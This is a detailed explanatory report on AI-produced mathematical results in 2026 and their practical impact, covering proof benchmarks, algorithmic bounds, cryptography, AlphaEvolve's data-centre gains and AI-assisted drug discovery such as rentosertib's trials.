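In those tests, the best public models proved two of the ten lemmas. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that amateurs and professionals who linked several models together proved only one more. OpenAI's internal model seems to have solved five and Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. Together, the two companies' systems solved about eight, at least partially, with only about three solved by both.

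OpenAI at first thought that six of its proofs were probably right, but in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) it conceded that its proof of the second problem was wrong. It also acknowledged that people sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to clarify parts of proofs after expert feedback, and in some cases picked the best of a few attempts. Picking the best attempt can make a large difference. If a model is right one time in three and its attempts are independent, an expert who can recognize a correct proof will find one among five attempts 87 percent of the time, but the expert has then done an important part of the work. Google said its entry involved no human intervention.

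Many of the answers were wrong, and the errors were hard to spot. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". A wrong answer might overstate a published theorem or contain a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Liu's team later collected 94 attempted solutions to the problems from both rounds to test tools that check solutions, and 59 were invalid.

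For the second round, in June, the organizers planned to run any non-public models themselves and hire anonymous reviewers. Expert referees evaluated 39 solutions that four systems produced for another ten unpublished problems, and the organizers released all the logs. *AI and Math State of the Art* reports seven problems solved cleanly, two that needed minor fixes and one wrong. These figures apparently count the best answer to each problem from any system, since the most accurate system, ProofCouncil, solved six. The cost per problem ranged from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a direct prompt to $4,800 for the UCLA Moonshot system.

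Only one leading model, GPT-5.5 Pro, really competed, so the second round provides little evidence about the companies' in-house models. Public models did seem to be improving quickly, from three solutions in February to about six in June, although ten problems is a small sample and the second set may have been easier.

### Erdős problems in bulk

In May, AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, solved 9 of 353 formalized Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, or 9 percent. Lean checked every proof, but it was still important to check that the formal statements matched the original problems, because several Erdős problems have wording that a human must clarify first.

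Aletheia had earlier attempted 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Human reviewers judged 13 of its answers meaningful. Four appeared to be new solutions, and the other nine were solutions already in the literature. OpenAI had missed this distinction in its October 2025 claim. Reviewers also had to deal with 137 flawed papers.

| Test, all in 2026 | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
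| Aletheia, early in the year | 700 Erdős problems | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| First Proof, February | 10 unpublished lemmas | 5 by OpenAI, 6 by Google | 50–60% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| First Proof, June | 10 unpublished problems | 6 by the best system | 60% |
| OpenAI, August | Undisclosed | 10 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | 372 groups | 9% |

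The First Proof rates are high partly because the mathematicians who posed the February lemmas had already proved them, so each was known to have a proof that a person could find. An open problem may need ideas that nobody has had, or may even be impossible to settle from the usual axioms. First Proof is therefore a better guide to how useful a model would be to a working mathematician, while the Erdős tests are a better guide to how often it can solve problems that people have left unsolved.

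OpenAI's October rate of 9 percent is much higher than AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5 percent, but the problem lists and the standards were different. If only results with a Lean proof count, as they did for Nexus, the October rate falls to about 4 percent, which is still higher. OpenAI's list also reportedly consisted of major open problems, whereas Nexus worked on Erdős's problems, which range from famous to obscure.

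### Whether the publicity charge can rest on falsity

The ten August theorems, about 156 of the October groups and the Riemann hypothesis have all passed a proof checker, so the charge that AI mathematics is mainly publicity can't be based on the results being false. OpenAI has made false claims, including its early estimate for First Proof and the three papers it withdrew, but it corrected those within days. These errors are a good reason not to rely on an unformalized October paper until a specialist has read it.

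Critics have a stronger case when they object to how companies select and present their results. The August announcement left out the failures, and the experts who criticized it to Scientific American complained about missing credit, not false theorems. In October OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, which answers part of the criticism. OpenAI claims only about 234 full solutions, so counting the 722 papers as 722 solved problems overstates its claim by a factor of about three.

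## Which results have been put to use outside mathematics

A theorem that passes a proof checker has reached the first of the four levels of outcome. By early December 2026, several of the AI results had reached the second level because other researchers had built on them. The best-documented cases of everyday use outside mathematics came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs and mostly doesn't prove theorems. No AI-proved theorem is known to have brought a measured benefit to people outside research.

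| Result | Furthest level reached |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's data centers and AI training | 3: a working tool |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | 2: use by other researchers |
| Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4 | 2 |
| Fourier transform below n log n | 2 |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 2 |
| Quasi-Riemann and Riemann hypotheses | 2 |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations | 1: a checked result |
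| Linear-time minimum spanning trees | 1 |
| Origin of the elliptic-curve seeds | 1 |

### What other researchers have built

The unit distance result is the oldest of the famous ones, so people have had the most time to use it. In August OpenAI listed five later papers that the result had inspired. In one of them, Thomas Bloom and three colleagues disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture was that in any large set of numbers, either the count of different sums of pairs or the count of different products must be close to the square of the set's size. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the first ten powers of 2 have 55 sums but only 19 products.

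Another of the five papers, inspired by an AI result, is about finding the two points that are furthest apart in a large set. It shows that in high dimensions no method is much faster than comparing every pair, provided that a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This strong form is a conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are. AI-generated papers from Anthropic and OpenAI refuted it in October, a few months after the theorem that relied on it as its main assumption.

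Researchers outside OpenAI built on the new bound on matrix multiplication within weeks. OpenAI's October proof showed that a faster method exists but did not construct one. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, supplied an explicit method on 27 October, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave another on 30 October. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites further work, including a manuscript by Yuval Filmus with its own Lean proof. For OpenAI's paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, Leech and colleagues found one outside follow-up by 10 October, and four other papers in OpenAI's release that cite the result.

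All of these uses are by mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. Several of the theorems are about algorithms, though, which should be the easiest kind of mathematics to apply.

### Matrix multiplication and the missing constant

Computers multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, constantly in engineering simulations and in training neural networks. The schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen cut each matrix into four quarters and found a way to combine them with seven multiplications of quarters instead of eight. Repeating the trick on ever smaller pieces brings the count down to about n^2.81. The October result lowers the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. For n = 10,000 the formulas give:

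| Method | Multiplications, before constants |
|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 1 trillion |
| Strassen | 170 billion |
| Exponent 9/4 | 1 billion |

The new count is about 170 times smaller than Strassen's, but the exponent only describes how the number of steps grows with n, and the formula leaves out a constant factor. If the new method took 1,000 × n^2.25 steps, it would be about six times slower than Strassen's at this size.

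The actual constant is far worse than that. Pass calls his version "galactic", computer scientists' word for an impractical algorithm, and describes the constants as enormous. Like Strassen, he cuts each matrix into a grid of blocks and multiplies the grids with fewer block products than usual. He saves products by packing polynomial multiplications together, so that c multiplications give c + 2 answers. The packed polynomials are slightly longer than the originals, and each round of the construction adds a fixed overhead. The saving outweighs this extra work only if he applies the packing in many variables at once. Every extra variable makes the grid larger, which is why the constants are so large.

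Strassen's grid is 2 × 2. A rough calculation from Pass's formulas suggests that Pass's grid would need more than 10^100 rows to beat Strassen's exponent, and more still to reach 9/4. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Someone may well find a version with much smaller blocks, but they would have to be vastly smaller for the method to be practical.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot go below 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was astonished less by the value than that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2, which he had not expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the paper also proves that multiplying matrices of any size n takes at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or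 divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, about 340 times fewer than Strassen's method takes. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a much better practical method, but it doesn't help anyone find one, and Maier expects no change in practical computing.

### How the Fourier saving grew

The consultant John Cook judged OpenAI's October method for the Fourier transform to be of "absolutely no practical value, for now". But Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, also thought that the tiny crack in the old limit might grow, and within seven weeks it did:

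| Result | Steps for n measurements | Saving for a billion measurements, before constants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, 1965 | n log n | – |
| OpenAI, October | n (log n)^0.9999999999999 | 3 parts in 10 trillion |
| A refinement, November | n (log n)^0.997 | 1 percent |
| OpenAI, 24 November | about n (log n)^0.5 | up to 5.5-fold |

The refinement comes from *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026), which builds on a series of small improvements by others and has its own Lean proof.

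A real fivefold saving would matter a great deal, because the transform runs in every phone and MRI scanner. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) gives several reasons why the saving probably isn't real. The theorem counts only arithmetic operations and ignores the movement of data in and out of memory, which takes up most of the time in real programs. It also allows the method to multiply by any constants, including huge or numerically delicate ones. OpenAI supplied neither a program nor a figure for the constant factor.

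The same paper proves that, in this model, no method can do much better than n times the square root of log n. For a million measurements, the square root of the logarithm is about 4.5, so Maier estimates that engineers could gain at most a factor of four or five, again before constants. They may gain more from lowering the constant. Alman and Rao, in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*, reduced it to 3.75, compared with 5 for the textbook method and about 3.78 for the best earlier one. This saves less than 1 percent over the previous record, but the saving doesn't require an astronomically long signal.

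An advance that specialists consider enormous may make no practical difference to an engineer. OpenAI's method for multiplying whole numbers originally lowered the exponent of the logarithm by only 2⁻¹⁸², a decimal with more than 50 zeros after the point. Harvey, who had co-invented the method it builds on, called this a "gobsmackingly enormous improvement" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). Every earlier advance since 1971 had removed a factor that grows more slowly than any power of the logarithm, however small. Harvey and most others had thought that his method could not be improved on. After two weeks of hard work, he understood only a small part of the new one.

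In *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin traces this impracticality to two steps of the multiplication method. The first breaks one large transform into many smaller ones whose lengths are different prime numbers. It can use each prime only once, so longer inputs require larger and larger primes. The second performs parts of these transforms simultaneously, which saves a little work on each batch, but only when the batches are gigantic. Buterin thinks most, but not all, of the recent AI algorithms are impractical.

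### Two more algorithms

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and asks whether some choice of values meets them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, and the hypothesis said that the time needed to solve the problem must grow exponentially with n. The hypothesis is false, because the time taken by the methods from Anthropic and OpenAI grows more slowly than that. These methods are faster than exponential-time methods only when n is large enough, and someone has calculated how large it must be.

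Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, worked out how large a puzzle would have to be for the new methods to overtake the best existing ones. For counting solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, Anthropic's method would need a puzzle with about 2^33,858 conditions. With Claude's help, Majdoddin improved the method and lowered this to about 2^420, or 10^126. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) variables. OpenAI's method would need an even larger puzzle.

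He also proved that no method in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, however its constants are tuned. Chip designers routinely solve puzzles of this kind with millions of variables, using programs that have no useful worst-case guarantee but work well on the puzzles that come up in practice.

The minimum spanning tree algorithm has the opposite problem, because the old methods were already fast. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as towns on a power grid. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that theorists had wanted for decades. Its running time is proportional to the number of links, and it makes no random choices. Aaronson reported on his blog that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had supplied the main ideas.

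But a method that uses random choices had achieved the same speed in 1995. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published one without randomness that is slower only by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most 4 for any network that a computer could store. So the new algorithm could improve the formula by a factor of about four at most, and a slightly worse constant than Chazelle's would cancel that gain. In practice people mostly use much simpler methods from the 1950s, and the new algorithm will probably change very little outside textbooks.

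A more promising group of theorems is about methods people already use. Fortnow's guide to the October release lists one on "graph switches". A biologist who wants to know whether a food web has an unusual pattern can compare it with random webs in which each species has the same number of links. She makes each random web by repeatedly picking two links and swapping their ends. The theorem guarantees that, whatever the link counts, the number of swaps needed to randomize the web stays manageable as webs get larger. That gives her a reason to trust the method in cases where there was none before, though the guaranteed number may be far larger than the number of swaps she would actually run.

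### What engineers can do with Navier–Stokes and Riemann

The Navier–Stokes result describes an idealized fluid and does not yet let engineers do anything new. Treating air as continuous works well down to about 70 billionths of a meter, the average distance an air molecule travels between collisions. As a breakdown approaches, the motion is concentrated in a smaller and smaller region, so the equations stop describing real air before the breakdown happens.

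Engineers also solve the equations only approximately. They divide the space around a wing into cells, approximate the swirls smaller than a cell, and compare the results with wind-tunnel tests. They have never needed to know whether an exact solution always exists. The proof might eventually help test simulation software, because a program that runs smoothly through a known breakdown must be getting something wrong. That would require breakdowns simple enough to simulate on a grid, but the solutions in these proofs are very intricate.

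The Riemann hypothesis has a closer connection to working software. To make an RSA key, a computer needs two secret primes of about 300 digits each. It picks large random numbers and checks them with the Miller–Rabin test. Each round tries one "base", and for any non-prime, at least three quarters of the possible bases show that it isn't prime. The chance that a non-prime passes 40 random rounds is therefore less than 1 in 10^24.

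In 1976 Gary Miller proposed a version without randomness, which was guaranteed to work only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. A later refinement showed that, under the same condition, trying every base up to 2(ln n)² is enough. For a 300-digit prime, that is about a million bases. The November proof guarantees that this version works, but it needs about 25,000 times as many rounds as the random one to remove a chance of error that is already negligible in practice. There has also been an alternative, at least in theory, since 2002, when three Indian computer scientists found a test that needs neither randomness nor the hypothesis.

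Leech and colleagues rated the practical value of the quasi-Riemann theorem as "none" because the randomized versions of such algorithms are already fast. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make encryption less safe, because it gives no method for factoring, and an attacker who thought the hypothesis would help could already have assumed it was true.

This limits the practical use of famous proofs in general, because programmers can rely on a statement everyone believes without waiting for a proof, and most had long believed this one. Results that overturn a common belief or construct something new have more potential to change practice.

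### Breaking codes, and explaining one

In cryptography, a purely mathematical discovery can have immediate consequences, because an attack on a widely used code would force companies and governments to replace it. So far, no published AI result has forced such a replacement. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, classifies two results that Anthropic published in July as "academic cryptanalysis". In that field, an attack counts as progress if it beats the best earlier one, even if carrying it out would still take longer than the age of the universe.

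Anthropic later published a quantum attack on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The US standard for encryption that should withstand quantum computers, adopted in 2024, relies on problems about such grids. According to vitalik.eth, the attack's running time is "quasi-polynomial", meaning it grows only a little faster than a power of the key length. The attack may worry the people who choose standards long before anyone can carry it out, because replacing an encryption method across the internet takes many years. But it needs a large quantum computer, and its danger to real keys depends on the constants in its running time, as with matrices.

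In August OpenAI had proved that a related problem, finding the grid point closest to a given point, is hard to solve even approximately. This doesn't contradict the attack, because the theorem is about the hardest grids, while encryption uses specially structured ones and needs typical cases to be hard.

In December vitalik.eth also passed on a rumor of a faster attack on elliptic curves, which protect many websites and most cryptocurrencies. The best general attack on a common type of key takes about 2^128 steps, and the rumored one would take about 2^85. He thinks a very expensive attack could then break some existing systems. If the rumor is true, the attack would have more practical effect than anything else here, but nobody had published one as of early December.

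Claude has also made one widely used code look safer. Several elliptic curves in a US standard from 2000 come from "seeds", numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. A scrambling function turns each seed into a curve. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found one whose curve had a secret weakness. On 16 October Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

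A seed produced in this way leaves much less room for deliberate choice, so a backdoor is much less plausible. Engineers can immediately use the finding as a reason not to replace the curves. The work was closer to detective work than to proving a theorem, and it required a candidate explanation that anyone could test by running the generator and comparing the output.

### AlphaEvolve

The improvements that have clearly reached everyday use are much less glamorous. AlphaEvolve asks Google's Gemini models to write many versions of a program, scores each one automatically, and keeps changing the best. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported what the company had done with the results:

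- **Scheduling.** A short rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It had been running for more than a year.
- **Training.** A better way to divide up large matrix multiplications made that part of the code 23 percent faster and cut the training time of Gemini by 1 percent.
- **Running models.** Changes to the low-level code for FlashAttention, a standard component of language models, made it up to 32.5 percent faster.
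- **Chip design.** AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google planned to include the change in a coming AI chip. It gave no percentage for this one.

These are third-level results, and the first is large in absolute terms. In a fleet of a million machines, 0.7 percent is equivalent to 7,000 extra machines. Google has a direct financial reason to measure such savings. Outsiders benefit only if the savings lead to cheaper or better services, which is hard to measure.

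The training figure also shows that speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole by less. The 23 percent gain applied to one component, and everything else took as long as before. Similarly, a theorem that speeds up one step of a simulation would have a much smaller effect on the total running time.

AlphaEvolve also made a theoretical improvement to matrix multiplication in 2025, when it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. This result drew far more attention from mathematicians than the training code did. But the change that saved Google time made better use of the chip's memory and did not reduce the number of multiplications.

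The system does best when a computer can score each attempt. Quanta Magazine reported that in a trial on 67 mathematical problems, it slightly improved the best known answer to 23 and matched it for another 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who worked on the trial with Terence Tao, thought a specialist could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team needed only a day or two for each. Data centers suit this kind of search especially well, because Google can simulate a new scheduling rule on past workloads and then install it without asking anyone else.

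### Proofs that software is correct

The ability to write Lean proofs may turn out to be more useful than the theorems people have proved with it. A program is a mathematical object, so one can state what it should do and prove that it always does it, whereas testing only shows that it worked on the cases someone tried.

People used computer-checked proofs about software long before AI could write them. Since 2017, Firefox has included cryptographic code with a proof that it computes the right answers. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system for devices that must not fail, proved that about 8,700 lines of code meet their specification, but the proof took them around 20 person-years. Because such proofs take so much work, hardly anyone writes them for ordinary software.

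AI could make it much cheaper to prove that software works correctly. If Claude can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, it can presumably write many of the long but fairly routine proofs that programs need. It is harder to find an AI-written proof that already protects software in everyday use, so this third-level benefit is likely but not yet established. Checking that the right statement has been proved is also harder for software. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, but a full description of what a banking system should do could run to thousands, and if that description is wrong, money could still go missing even if the proof is flawless.

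### The same AI, used for ordinary work

An engineer can ask an AI that is good at mathematics to derive a formula, fit a model to measurements or write a simulation, all with mathematics that has long been in textbooks. When this works, the company benefits from the AI's skill, and would benefit just as much if the AI had never produced a new mathematical result.

There is good evidence that mathematicians themselves save time with AI. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney told Quanta Magazine in April that he could do an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken him two weeks two years earlier. Gómez-Serrano estimated that he spent about two-thirds of his time using AI. Ernest Ryu first used ChatGPT to fill in details for his lecture notes, and it sometimes found an error in his reasoning or a simpler proof than his.

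These are individual impressions, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. A typical user will also save less time than a mathematician who has learned what the model is good at. But very few people will ever need to multiply matrices with 10^100 rows, whereas people in every technical field commonly do the work described here, testing an idea on a computer to see whether it is worth pursuing.

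Williamson added that most of his experiments don't work. If only one in ten did, he would still spend a little over three hours per success.

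## How quickly AI has produced results in health

A drug that fails in patients may have taken ten years to get that far, whereas Williamson loses about 20 minutes when one of his computer experiments fails. By early December 2026, no new drug discovered by AI appears to have won approval, though US regulators are due to decide early in 2027 on one that some people count as discovered by AI. Patients have benefited sooner from AI that helps read mammograms and from AI that suggested a new use for an old arthritis drug.

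### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

The best-documented AI drug is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which scars the lungs until they can't take in enough air. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Two drugs that US regulators approved in 2014 slow the decline but don't reverse it.

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to find both the target and the molecule. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, described how:

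1. A program called PandaOmics ranked genes as possible targets. It combined data on gene activity in patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and with text from papers, grant applications and clinical trials.
2. The researchers limited the search to kinases, proteins that switch other proteins on or off, and favored ones that a small molecule could block and that few people had linked to the disease. A kinase called TNIK came first. Cancer researchers already knew it, but nobody had studied it as a target in IPF.
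3. A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. It relied on structures of the protein that other scientists had published.
4. Chemists made and tested the most promising molecules. The first ones blocked TNIK well, but liver enzymes broke them down quickly and they dissolved poorly. Further changes led to rentosertib.

People made several of the important choices and used laboratory tests to determine which of the software's suggestions to keep. Insilico said the budget for all of this work was about $2.6 million.

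Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) gives the early dates below, and *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the company's researchers, gives the Phase 2a dates. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 patient on 9 September. Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) gives the planned dates.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
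| Start of project to drug candidate | 2019 to December 2020 | Under 18 months |
| Candidate to first human dose | December 2020 to November 2021 | 11 months |
| First human dose to start of Phase 2a | November 2021 to June 2023 | 19 months |
| Phase 2a | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months |
| End of Phase 2a to first Phase 3 patient | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months |
| Phase 3, until first results | September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) | 39 months |
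| Results to approval | December 2029 to September 2030 (planned) | 9 months |

If the trial succeeds without delays, the whole path to approval will have taken about 11 years. This fits the expectation of the trial's lead investigator that approval will come three to four years after the first Phase 3 dose.

Only the stage in the first row was clearly faster than usual. When it launched the Phase 3 trial in July, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave 2.5 to 4 years as the normal time from the start of a project to a drug candidate. By that standard, AI saved 12 to 30 months, and the path would have taken 12 to 13.5 years without it. That saving is valuable because many people who have IPF today will not live another two years. But it is much smaller than the early headlines about discovery in 18 months might suggest.

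Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI usually helps a company get to a drug candidate, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." Most of the Phase 3 schedule is recruitment. The company expects enrolling 320 patients to take 26 months, and the last of them must then take the pill or a placebo for a year.

The table has no Phase 2b. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico would skip that stage in China. Phase 2b normally helps to confirm a drug's effect and dose in a larger group of patients. Skipping it can save any company time, whether or not AI designed the molecule, but the company then starts Phase 3 with less evidence. Even without Phase 2b, two years passed between the last Phase 2a visit and the first Phase 3 dose.

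### What the Phase 2a trial found

The Phase 2a results, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, come from 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned 17 to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses: 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, or 60 milligrams once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and neither doctors nor patients knew which treatment each patient was taking.

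The trial's main purpose was to test safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that 71 to 83 percent of patients in each group, including the placebo group, had an adverse event. Serious adverse events were less evenly spread, affecting seven of the 18 patients on 60 milligrams once a day and three of the 17 on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

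The change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, attracted attention. Capacity rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the 60-milligram group (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). An average gain is striking because patients with IPF rarely improve.

But the drug's estimated effect is the difference between the groups, about 119 milliliters. Combining the two intervals puts that difference roughly between −11 and 248 milliliters, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that rentosertib has no effect on lung capacity. The 60-milligram group also had the best result of three groups, and the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the true effect.

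A single odd measurement can matter in groups this small. Two patients' readings, one of them on placebo, changed by more than 600 milliliters between screening and the start of treatment. One such error in a group of 17 shifts the average by about 35 milliliters. The researchers repeated their analysis without these two patients. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, although coughing improved in the 60-milligram group.

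Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* describes a trial of another drug that might have looked like a success if it had ended at 12 weeks. Patients on the higher dose seemed to be doing well until week 10, but by week 26 they had lost about 158 milliliters, compared with 64 in the control group.

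Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will last 52 weeks, which deals with this problem. Its 320 patients, all in China, are still far fewer than the 1,177 patients from several countries in the trial of nerandomilast, a drug from conventional research. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that American patients on the higher dose lost about 126 milliliters of lung capacity in a year, compared with about 258 for those on placebo. US regulators approved nerandomilast in October 2025, so by 2030 doctors will want to know whether rentosertib adds anything to it.

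### Success rates by phase

One drug can't show whether AI makes success more likely. In the most widely cited analysis of this question, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) examined the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the raw counts, which are smaller than the percentages suggest. The IQVIA Institute, which tracks the drug industry, has since compared success rates over the most recent three years at small companies with and without AI (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*).

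| | AI drugs, 2024 count | Usual rate | AI drugs at small companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% | 75% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29–40% | Same as similar companies without AI |
| Phase 3 | Too few | About 60% | Too few |

The Phase 1 advantage has appeared in two analyses, though both may include the same early drugs. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 is the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at making molecules with good drug properties but does not yet make the choice of target any less risky.

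*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes a less flattering explanation for the Phase 1 figures, from Andreas Bender and others. They note that most AI programs work on established targets with familiar kinds of chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A fair test would compare AI drugs with conventional drugs aimed at equally well-known targets, but IQVIA matched companies by type and size instead.

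The data firm PitchBook read the Phase 2 figure more favorably, comparing the 40 percent with an industry average of 29 percent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Ten trials are far too few to show an improvement. If the true rate for AI drugs were also 29 percent, ten trials would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time. Four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent, so AI could be lowering the Phase 2 success rate or doubling it.

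Between 2003 and 2011, about 64 percent of drugs passed Phase 1, 32 percent of those passed Phase 2, 60 percent of the remainder passed Phase 3, and regulators approved 83 percent of what was left. At those rates, about ten of every 100 drugs entering trials are approved. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 75 percent and changed nothing else, about 12 would be. The two extra medicines would be welcome, but most candidates would still fail, and more of them would fail in later phases, when trials are larger and cost more.

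None of this has made the industry faster overall. Roland reports that total drug development time in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, partly because trials took longer to enroll patients.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Jayatunga and colleagues counted AI-designed molecules, vaccines, existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and drugs against targets that AI had found. IQVIA also counts programs in which AI chose the disease or the group of patients. In IQVIA's sample, AI most often designed a molecule against a known target, less often found the target, and did both in only a handful of cases, as with rentosertib.

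The choice of definition decides whether AI has already delivered a medicine:

| Drug | What AI or simulation contributed | Furthest point by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Target and molecule | Phase 3 under way |
| Zasocitinib | Simulation helped to design the molecule | Phase 3 succeeded, US decision due in early 2027 |
| Baricitinib | New use for an approved drug | Approved for Covid-19 in 2022 |
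| REC-994 | New use for a known compound | Dropped after Phase 2 |
| DSP-1181 | Molecule | Dropped after Phase 1 |

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the strongest candidate for a first approval of a new molecule. In June 2026 the Japanese company Takeda announced that the pill had outperformed an approved rival, deucravacitinib, in a Phase 3 trial. After 16 weeks, more than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin. This was over 2.5 times the rate on deucravacitinib, which implies a rate of about 14 percent for that drug. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted Takeda's application in September, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027.

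The biotechnology company Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger began work on zasocitinib around 2016, relying on a physics-based method that calculates how a small change to a molecule affects how strongly it binds to a protein. Many news outlets called the pill AI-designed, but this method doesn't learn from examples, as AI systems usually do. The target wasn't new either, since deucravacitinib acts on the same protein, and its approval in 2022 proved that blocking that protein helps patients. If zasocitinib counts as an AI result, then AI has reached the fourth level of outcome, a measured benefit to people outside research, but it would be more accurate to credit computers in general.

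Baricitinib is a better example of a quick health result from AI than some that people mention more often. In early 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI used AI to search a large collection of medical facts for an existing drug that might help against Covid-19, and picked baricitinib, an arthritis pill. US regulators authorized its emergency use that November and gave full approval in 2022. In the British RECOVERY trial of about 8,000 hospital patients, 12 percent of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14 percent of the others.

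That is a measured benefit, and the first authorization came about nine months after the idea. This speed was possible because doctors had been prescribing the drug for years and already knew its side effects, and because the pandemic let trials recruit patients very quickly. AI proposed the use but didn't discover the molecule, so the drug doesn't count as AI-discovered under the strict definition. No drug that met that definition was on the market when IntuitionLabs updated its review in October, and neither of the leading contenders was due for a decision before the end of the year.

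### Programs that stopped, and one that has yet to start

BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its workforce after its own lead drug candidate failed, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of clinical failures. The British company Exscientia abandoned a cancer drug when a competitor's data suggested that the approach had limited effect. Exscientia and a Japanese partner had also developed DSP-1181, which was among the first AI-designed molecules to enter trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that the partners dropped it after Phase 1 even though it had seemed safe.

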